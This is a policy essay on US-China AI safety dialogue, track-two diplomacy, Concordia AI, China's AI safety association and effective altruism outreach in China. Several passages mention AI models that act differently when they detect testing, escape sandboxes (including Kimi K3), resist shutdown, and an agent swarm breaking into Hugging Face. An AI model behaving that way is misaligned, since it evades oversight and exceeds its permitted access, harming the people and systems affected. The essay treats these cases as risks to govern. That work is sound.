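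IDAIS produced strong warnings in Chinese, signed by respected Chinese scientists. An official who wants to raise the risk of losing control of AI can cite Yao instead of a foreign charity. That is useful, even though nobody has shown that it changed any particular policy.

### Subjects that are safe to discuss

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) argued that governments could act on the Venice proposals without strengthening China's offensive capabilities or revealing what Western models can do. Countries would plan how to convene their AI safety authorities in an emergency and agree on a minimum level of preparation. He also supported a shared framework for stopping development at certain levels of risk, and independent research on how to check developers' safety tests. But he warned that detailed technical exchanges could accidentally improve Chinese AI,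 so governments should review each one first.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that the two governments list the kinds of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks should never target, along with other cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a sensible place to start because neither government loses anything by preventing it. Xiao expects the effects of AI on children, jobs and education to be the least sensitive subjects. They are also the furthest from loss of control, and two delegations could spend a whole meeting on them and be satisfied without discussing that risk.

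At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested more technical exchanges on testing for loss of control. These would include how to test models that behave differently once they realise they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how developers can build sandboxes that models can't escape. Both countries have a reason to care about this, since American and Chinese models have escaped from their sandboxes.

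Singer, Xiao and Sheehan between them suggested most of the subjects below. The last column shows how the dangers of joint research that Bucknall and colleagues identified apply to each subject.

| Subject | What experts can discuss | What they should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Whom to call and what to tell them | Which of their own networks are weak |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Forbidden targets, checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Working attack methods, data on dangerous pathogens |
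| Loss of control | What counts as resisting shutdown, general sandbox design | Results from unreleased models, sandbox flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Verification | What evidence would convince an outsider | How they protect their chips and data centres |

An engineer can tell a Chinese colleague that a test computer should have no route to the internet, because any security textbook explains this. Describing the exact flaw that let a model escape from one last month is riskier, since other developers may still have it. The engineer should wait until those developers have had time to fix it, or at least ask the security team at work before travelling.

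Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks it is too early for anything like arms control. The two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so he would work on standards and guidelines first.

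### From Geneva to the 2026 summits

The first official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese complained about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The Carnegie Endowment later judged that the meeting had produced no meaningful progress. The governments didn't hold another round for more than two years.

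The two governments returned to the subject when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said that it was extremely important for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had described the aim more broadly, saying that the countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI.

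Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work. The first AI session took place around the same time, as part of the trade consultations.

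Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the warning channel during Xi's state visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". In the White House text, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, not safety researchers' usual term for AI far beyond human ability. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

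Around 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the United States had begun by "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he described a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. Bessent expected the November round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

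Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed different priorities after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* starts with a shared definition of major risk, since countries that disagree about what counts as serious can't coordinate much else. The next item is rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and what happens if a government doesn't report one. The last is more say for China and other countries in how the world governs AI. Both lists include incidents, but only Bessent's includes testing before release.

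It isn't clear whether the November round took place. In October, China's foreign ministry refused to give a date and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still discussing what the next talks should cover, and Caixin, the Chinese magazine that published it, still described the meeting as set for that month. The firm results by then were the September session and the agreement to build a channel.

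### When to send a warning

The two governments haven't said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. An attack in July 2026 shows why it is hard to agree on which incidents to report. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An American official might see this as a crime against a private company, not a threat to national security, while a Chinese official might want a call within the hour because Chinese developers publish models there.

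If the governments report everything, officials will start to ignore the warnings, but a warning that waits until an incident is clearly a matter of national security may come too late to prevent a mistake. Suppose an American company's agents get into a Chinese power grid by accident. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack, and a call from Washington could calm them. But Washington would first have to learn about it from the company, which may not yet know. The company also has the records that would show what the agents were doing, and so far companies are not included in the channel.

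A government may also prefer to keep quiet, since a warning would reveal that one of its companies has lost control of a model. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. After American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials couldn't get their Chinese counterparts to answer.

Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two countries only have to accept that both are vulnerable for such a system to work, and don't need to trust each other first. This seems right, and it makes the channel easier to achieve than an agreement to slow AI development. But Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the channel would reduce competition much.

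### Who can speak freely

Chinese participants are no freer to criticise their government in these dialogues than they were on the Sanders panel, and their signatures don't show what they would say in private. Xiao nearly admits the problem, writing that researchers need to be able to disagree openly without worrying that disagreeing will make future travel harder.

The same lack of independence makes Chinese participants more useful as messengers. If Fu Ying signs a statement on red lines, American readers learn that a former vice minister considers it safe to do so, and Chinese officials are likely to read it. A dissident could criticise Chinese policy much more frankly but would have little chance of being heard in the ministry. Chan also values official talks because a "green light from the top" lets other people in China know that they can take part.

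Some Americans also want these talks for reasons that could make Chinese experts less willing to speak. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking shows the United States where Chinese AI is going. She added that it helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow. Her argument may well persuade the sceptical Americans it was meant for, but it would give a Chinese engineer who read it a good reason not to take part, especially under the Counter-Espionage Law.

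### When talk replaces action

Politicians under pressure to regulate AI can point to a dialogue and do nothing else. The 2024 Geneva talks let both governments say they were taking AI risk seriously, but led to no agreement. A meeting that produces only a promise to meet again doesn't make any model safer, though it may still be worthwhile if it keeps people in contact.

If the new dialogue is doing more than that, the governments should be able to name the contacts for the warning channel and describe at least one kind of incident they would report by the end of a second round. Neither step would require them to reveal how their best models work.

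Talks on AI also depend on wider relations between the two countries. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Days earlier, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington tightened its export controls again in November, when the next round was due. Because the first AI session took place inside the trade consultations, a dispute about tariffs could also interrupt discussion of runaway models.

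Even so, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that the two governments should build channels now, although these will probably achieve little at first. If officials wait for relations to improve, an accident may happen first.

### What is left for private groups

Because of the official dialogue, a foreign charity no longer has to persuade either government that AI risk is worth discussing. It shouldn't act as an unofficial negotiator, since the other side may mistake a personal suggestion for an offer.

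Private expert talks are still valuable because official ones keep stopping. In the two years after Geneva, while the governments held no formal talks on AI, IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London. R. David Edelman of MIT has taken part in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). People who have argued with each other for that long can tell quite quickly whether an odd phrase in a draft reflects a real disagreement or a poor translation.

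Officials also need technical help. Xiao points out that the people who best understand frontier AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. Track-two groups can bring these experts and officials together before a crisis, and it's better if each government hears from its own country's experts.

These groups could start by testing possible rules for the warning channel. Ten experts from each country could review 20 publicly known incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox. Each team would decide separately which incidents its government should report, how soon and with what facts. The teams would then compare answers and record their disagreements in both languages. None of this would require an unreleased model or a secret test result. If both teams would report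 15 of the 20, their governments could use those to draft a reporting threshold and then negotiate over the other five.

This kind of preparation requires people who understand AI and can write precisely in Chinese and English, but nobody has to join effective altruism to do it. A group that used the meetings to recruit for the movement would give both governments a reason to stop listening to it.

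## Who should do the outreach, and under what name

Few people understand AI, write well in both Chinese and English, and can talk to a Chinese official without arousing suspicion. An outreach project usually has to choose a spokesperson who lacks at least one of these abilities.

| Messenger | Knowledge | Credibility in China | Legal position in China | Main risk to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign EA organisers | Strong on the ideas, often weak on China | Low | Can't recruit members or raise money | Losing access to China or a US security clearance |
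| Chinese people abroad | Often strong on both countries | Mixed | Chinese law applies when they return | Suspicion in both countries |
| Organisations based in China | Strong on both | Good with universities and companies | Fairly safe within official policy | Losing official goodwill |
| Senior Chinese scientists | Strong on AI and on Chinese politics | High | Safest, within official policy | Their position at home, attacks in Washington |
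| Western scientists | Strong on AI | High with other scientists | Can come as guests of a university | Criticism at home |
| AI companies | Best on the newest models | High on engineering, low for American firms on policy | Chinese firms must follow their regulator | Trade secrets and sales |

These are generalisations, and a foreigner who has taught in Shanghai for 20 years may do better than a Chinese professor nobody likes.

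### Foreigners, returnees and companies

Foreign EA organisers start with the biggest disadvantage. In the comments on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a Westerner who had done business in China wrote that people there used to see Western idealists as hypocrites. More recently, some had decided that young Westerners were sincere but "crazy in an ideological way". The commenter thought senior officials, many of them trained as engineers, would engage with technical arguments about causes and side effects but not with emotional appeals from Western intellectuals. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that engineers would be better suited to this outreach than activists.

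80,000 Hours thinks Chinese citizenship matters most in work close to the Chinese government, including AI governance research at universities and think tanks. It usually doesn't matter for translators or for people who work on coordination between countries, where a mix of nationalities can help. But almost any job based in China requires strong Chinese, and foreign scientists there have found it hard to fit in.

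Chinese people who live abroad can often explain China and their host country to each other, but Chinese ancestry doesn't replace the experience of living in China. One commenter on the 2023 post was frustrated at having to explain China even to American-born Chinese effective altruists, and wanted to tell them to live there for 20 years. Studying abroad also has drawbacks for Chinese citizens. 80,000 Hours notes that more than six months of foreign study can rule them out of some public jobs, such as police posts, and that since 2020 Britain has vetted Chinese postgraduates who want to study AI.

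Senior Chinese scientists can say things in public that would sound like foreign propaganda if a visitor said them. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi Jinping had praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, so nobody could easily dismiss the warning as an American plot. But the China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's aim of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains individual scientists and companies. Yao can much more easily call for more safety research than ask China to give up a technology its leaders want.

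Western scientists do best when a Chinese institution invites them. One commenter and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote an article on AI and existential risk for a Chinese academic newspaper, which had approached them after they published a piece in *Time*. They didn't need a Chinese organisation of their own, and the editors presumably knew what their readers and the censors would accept.

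American AI companies know the most about the strongest models, but they are poorly placed to ask China for restraint. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed their calls for a slowdown. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column, urges Beijing to cooperate on shared threats but still calls "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase". Several of these companies also refuse to serve Chinese users, so officials in Beijing hear warnings about products they can't legally try.

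Staff at Chinese companies don't have that problem. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. If so, a safety engineer at ByteDance who can show colleagues a failure in their own model may persuade them better than any visitor could.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI comes closest to combining these strengths in one organisation. It calls itself a social enterprise, usually a business with a public purpose. It was active by early 2022, and a forum user still called it Concordia Consulting in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, is a former J.P. Morgan investment banker, according to a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI.

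Tse has connections inside and outside China. GovAI, a British research centre where Tse is an affiliate, reports that Tse advises the World AI Conference on governance and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. Tse is also an AI expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Tse attended the British summit the year before. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager at Concordia AI, handles its work with the United Nations and on track-two dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*. Ng used to work at Peking University and helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that followed the British summit.

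Much of Concordia's work in 2026 was measuring and explaining. In July it published its yearly report on AI safety in China and, at the World AI Conference, launched a new version of its platform for tracking risks from frontier models. It also held a forum in Shanghai, with speakers including Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Its English newsletter fills a gap, since few people translate Chinese AI news into English, while Chinese readers get quick translations of Western AI news.

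Concordia also does outreach in the United States. In October a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). A foreign charity couldn't easily arrange an equivalent meeting in Hangzhou.

Concordia now tests models itself, so the main criticism of it in 2023, that it only did field-building and no technical work, is out of date. A better criticism today is that foreigners depend on it too much. It counts the papers and research groups in a field it also promotes, and many Western accounts, including news reports, repeat its figures. After interviewing Tse in 2025, the host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution concluded that the American and Chinese AI worlds were, roughly speaking, similar communities with familiar goals (The Cognitive Revolution's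 *Chinese AI*). This is partly true, but an organisation that exists to promote cooperation will naturally emphasise what the two countries share. Anyone who relies on Concordia should also talk to Chinese engineers who have never worked with it.

### How Chinese experts built a national safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is an example of what well-connected Chinese experts can build from a foreign idea. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how they built it, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

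The British government invited China to its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, despite strong criticism. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety there, and some Chinese experts who followed the talks wanted a Chinese equivalent. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome one, in response to comments from Max Tegmark.

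In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which gave some political cover to supporters of a Chinese AI safety institute. Several groups then seemed to compete to become that institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared whose creators claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng Yi announced one network in June and mentioned another, with a different name, in a speech at the United Nations in September.

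The association finally launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. A few weeks earlier, one of China's seven top officials had warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The founders had avoided favouring one institution by making the association a network of existing ones, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research bodies under the industry ministry. Fu Ying announced it in Paris and wrote that it had government support, though Singer and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what kind.

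Foreign contact clearly helped, because the British and American institutes gave the Chinese experts a model to copy and a reason for China to want its own institute. But Tegmark couldn't have founded a Chinese institute, because that took people such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who already had official connections and could present it as a way for China to take part in international discussions.

Company pledges point the same way. Only three Chinese companies signed the international safety commitments from Seoul, two of them on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Seventeen signed the industry alliance's domestic version, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The domestic pledge may have been easier to sign, because companies can meet some of its promises about anquan by censoring political answers. Still, the alliance reached companies that the foreign organisers hadn't.

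Once Chinese people adopt an idea as their own, they can change it. In an article about the new association, Fu Ying disagreed with Bengio's warnings about open models, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Many of China's best models are open, so a version of AI safety that favors openness suits Chinese companies. The association's name puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese.

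The association's owners are well connected, but that hasn't made it powerful. In a June 2025 study, Singer and colleagues could find no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association mainly represented China abroad and didn't test Chinese models, although some of its members did. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest still saw obstacles to turning its ambition into influence, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

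The association's members may achieve more in their other roles. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, chaired the first meeting of a standards group. Its vice-chairs include a representative of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A standard from that group could change what companies do, something the association in its present form probably can't do.

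### Lao Mein's case for jobs instead of talks

Lao Mein, a forum user who writes as a Chinese person living in China, argued in 2023 that foreign effective altruists should stop trying to inspire people there and pay them instead. The argument appears in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (April) and *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (May).

Both posts argue that effective altruism repels Chinese listeners because of the altruism itself. In the comments on the first, Lao Mein wrote that people admire hard work at a job but look down on volunteering, since anyone whose time was valuable wouldn't give it away. Lao Mein had lived on $12,000 a year without real hardship and saw no reason to give money to people who were better off than that. Lao Mein added that people who preach altruism are "probably part of a doomsday cult".

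AI safety had no such problem. When Lao Mein raised it with colleagues, they typically found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well, and went back to work. Lao Mein concluded that AI safety should quickly separate itself from effective altruism and from "rationality", a related movement about clear thinking that Lao Mein considered less off-putting but unnecessary.

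Lao Mein proposed an alternative: "You don't go around making speeches, you hire people." Donors should pay researchers unusually well to do technical work, preferably in an area easily recognised as science, such as interpretability. Lao Mein expected the researchers to tell their friends, the field to gain prestige, and officials who listen to experts to hear about it eventually. Lao Mein guessed that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates doing "field-building" in Beijing. Lao Mein thought $30,000 a year would hire a competent graduate, so ten would cost $300,000 a year in salaries. Lao Mein also advised employers not to ask applicants to promise never to work on making AI more capable, which Chinese researchers found repugnant.

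Lao Mein had little hope for a treaty, and argued in the first post that China's draft rules for generative AI didn't show a willingness to limit AI, just as rules for nuclear power stations don't show a willingness to give up nuclear weapons. In the second post, Lao Mein predicted that China would sign only a treaty that left it ahead, and might demand a major concession, such as American pressure on Taiwan to reunify. One reader replied that even if the Chinese government didn't believe AI could cause human extinction, it might accept limits at home in return for American ones if it saw AI as a threat to stability.

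Readers had other objections. One complained that the first post had almost no evidence and no links to Chinese sources. Another, who had left China by 2015, knew many young people there who cared about altruism and equality. This reader's interview about AI safety with the magazine *Sanlian Life Week* got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Two people writing as Chinese disagreed about which ideas put people off. One blamed the strange ones, such as uploading minds to computers, while Lao Mein thought people would accept mind uploading more readily than ending factory farming.

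These replies weaken Lao Mein's claim about China as a whole. Another commenter offered a more careful version, that many Chinese families remember being deceived by people who claimed to be morally superior. These families may therefore distrust people who advertise their altruism, even if they don't mind altruism itself. That would still be a good reason for a foreign organiser not to open a talk with the word "altruism".

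The most serious objection came from readers who doubted that people taking the jobs for the money would work on the hard problems without understanding why they were hard. One said that nanotechnology researchers had relabelled their existing work to get American government money, and that the original idea got lost. Chinese laboratories could do the same with AI safety, especially because the word anquan already covers cybersecurity and censorship. A donor can reduce this risk by paying for specific results, such as a test for models that hide their abilities, and asking a specialist to check them.

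Lao Mein estimated in May 2023 that fewer than ten people in China were doing technical alignment work. Concordia now counts 28 key research groups on frontier safety. Frontier safety is a wider category than alignment, but if only a third of those groups had two alignment researchers each, the total would still exceed Lao Mein's figure. The estimate may have been too low even in 2023, because Concordia had identified 11 groups within about a year of it. Lao Mein also feared that the field would be no bigger after five more years, but it grew within three.

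Still, the growth partly supports Lao Mein's advice, since most of these groups are at universities, where people have salaries and careers. But it happened largely without the unusually generous, foreign-funded pay that Lao Mein recommended. Independent researchers remain short of money, and EconoTimes notes that general donation figures don't show how much reaches them. A foreign donor could probably achieve more by legally supporting those researchers than by funding another post at Tsinghua.

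### When many groups can act alone

A cautious majority can't stop one optimistic group from publishing a bad translation or starting a clumsy campaign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each do something alone, the one who acts is usually whoever judged it most favourably, and that person may have made the biggest mistake in judging it.

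Suppose five groups are each considering a public campaign in China that would do harm. Each group judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the campaign would do good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With 20 groups, that chance rises to 88%, even though each group's chance of error is still 10%.

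The usual remedy is to consult others first. 80,000 Hours advises people who work on AI and China to build a good network and avoid acting alone "even when you think it is justified". But consultation can also stop good projects. The next table compares four ways of deciding when each of the five groups has the same 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
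|---|---|---|
| Any group can act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One group decides for everybody | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote works well because it goes wrong only if most of the groups make the same mistake. Giving every group a veto is as bad at letting good projects through as letting each group act alone is at stopping harmful ones. Relying on a single respected gatekeeper is much worse than a vote, unless the gatekeeper has far better judgement than everyone else.

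Members of real groups often make the same mistakes as each other. If all five learned about China from the same newsletter and the same friends, they might all be right or all be wrong, and a vote would do no better than a single gatekeeper. An organiser in London would therefore learn more from one sceptical engineer in Hangzhou than from four more colleagues in London. The organiser should also consult some of the Chinese participants who would have to live with the consequences.

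Relying on gatekeepers has other drawbacks. Organisers who wait for a few well-known people to approve their plans may lose years, as some believe happened after the 2018 advice on translation. Members of small networks can also overlook people. Lao Mein reported that Chinese effective altruists were interested in funding CSAGI, the alignment team whose founder was paying for everything personally. Lao Mein suspected that each side assumed the other would already have been in touch if money was needed.

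Consultation is most useful when a mistake would hurt other people and be hard to undo. A publisher should consult widely before choosing a Chinese term for existential risk, as should a foundation before announcing a programme with Chinese partners. A researcher who wants to discuss a published paper with a colleague over dinner doesn't need to ask anyone first.

### Dropping the EA label and hiding who is paying

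Effective altruism also has a political reputation that can hurt an AI safety project. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, accused think tanks linked to the movement of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish policy on China. A Chinese scientist who has read the article may worry that an invitation from an EA group comes from people who want to contain China.

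A speaker can honestly leave effective altruism out of a talk on whether models resist being shut down. The engineers in the audience can judge the evidence without knowing how the speaker became interested in it, just as they don't need to know the speaker's religion. The talk becomes dishonest if the speaker denies a connection to the movement when asked, or is secretly there to recruit for it.

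A good test of an omission is whether the listener would have decided differently if they had known the missing fact. A student might join a reading group on AI but not one whose organisers hope to send its best members to EA conferences. The NYU Shanghai fellowship left EA terms out of its advertising, which is acceptable if the organisers explained the connection to EA before anyone committed to eight weeks of meetings.

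Hiding a funder is much more serious, because Chinese partners have to report where foreign money comes from. If a foundation sends its money through a friend's company to avoid attention, its Chinese partner may sign a false statement without knowing it.

Secrecy about funding also helps American critics such as the Bitcoin Policy Institute. If a group publishes a list of its funders, critics can't present an ordinary grant as a discovery, though they will still make accusations. Concordia AI has more reason than most groups to keep a public list in English and Chinese, because it briefs American companies and its founder advises Chinese bodies.

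If a funder also supports groups that lobby for tighter chip controls, organizers should tell Chinese guests before they accept an invitation. Some will refuse, but that is better than having guests first learn about the lobbying from a state security officer.

Following Lao Mein's advice to separate AI safety from effective altruism therefore takes more than a new name. If the same donors choose the staff and the topics, they still control the project, and a journalist can easily show this. A real separation would let Chinese researchers decide what to study and what to publish, including results that embarrass the donors. A group that wants to spread effective altruism itself can't separate from it. It can choose a better Chinese name, but it has to tell people which movement they are joining.
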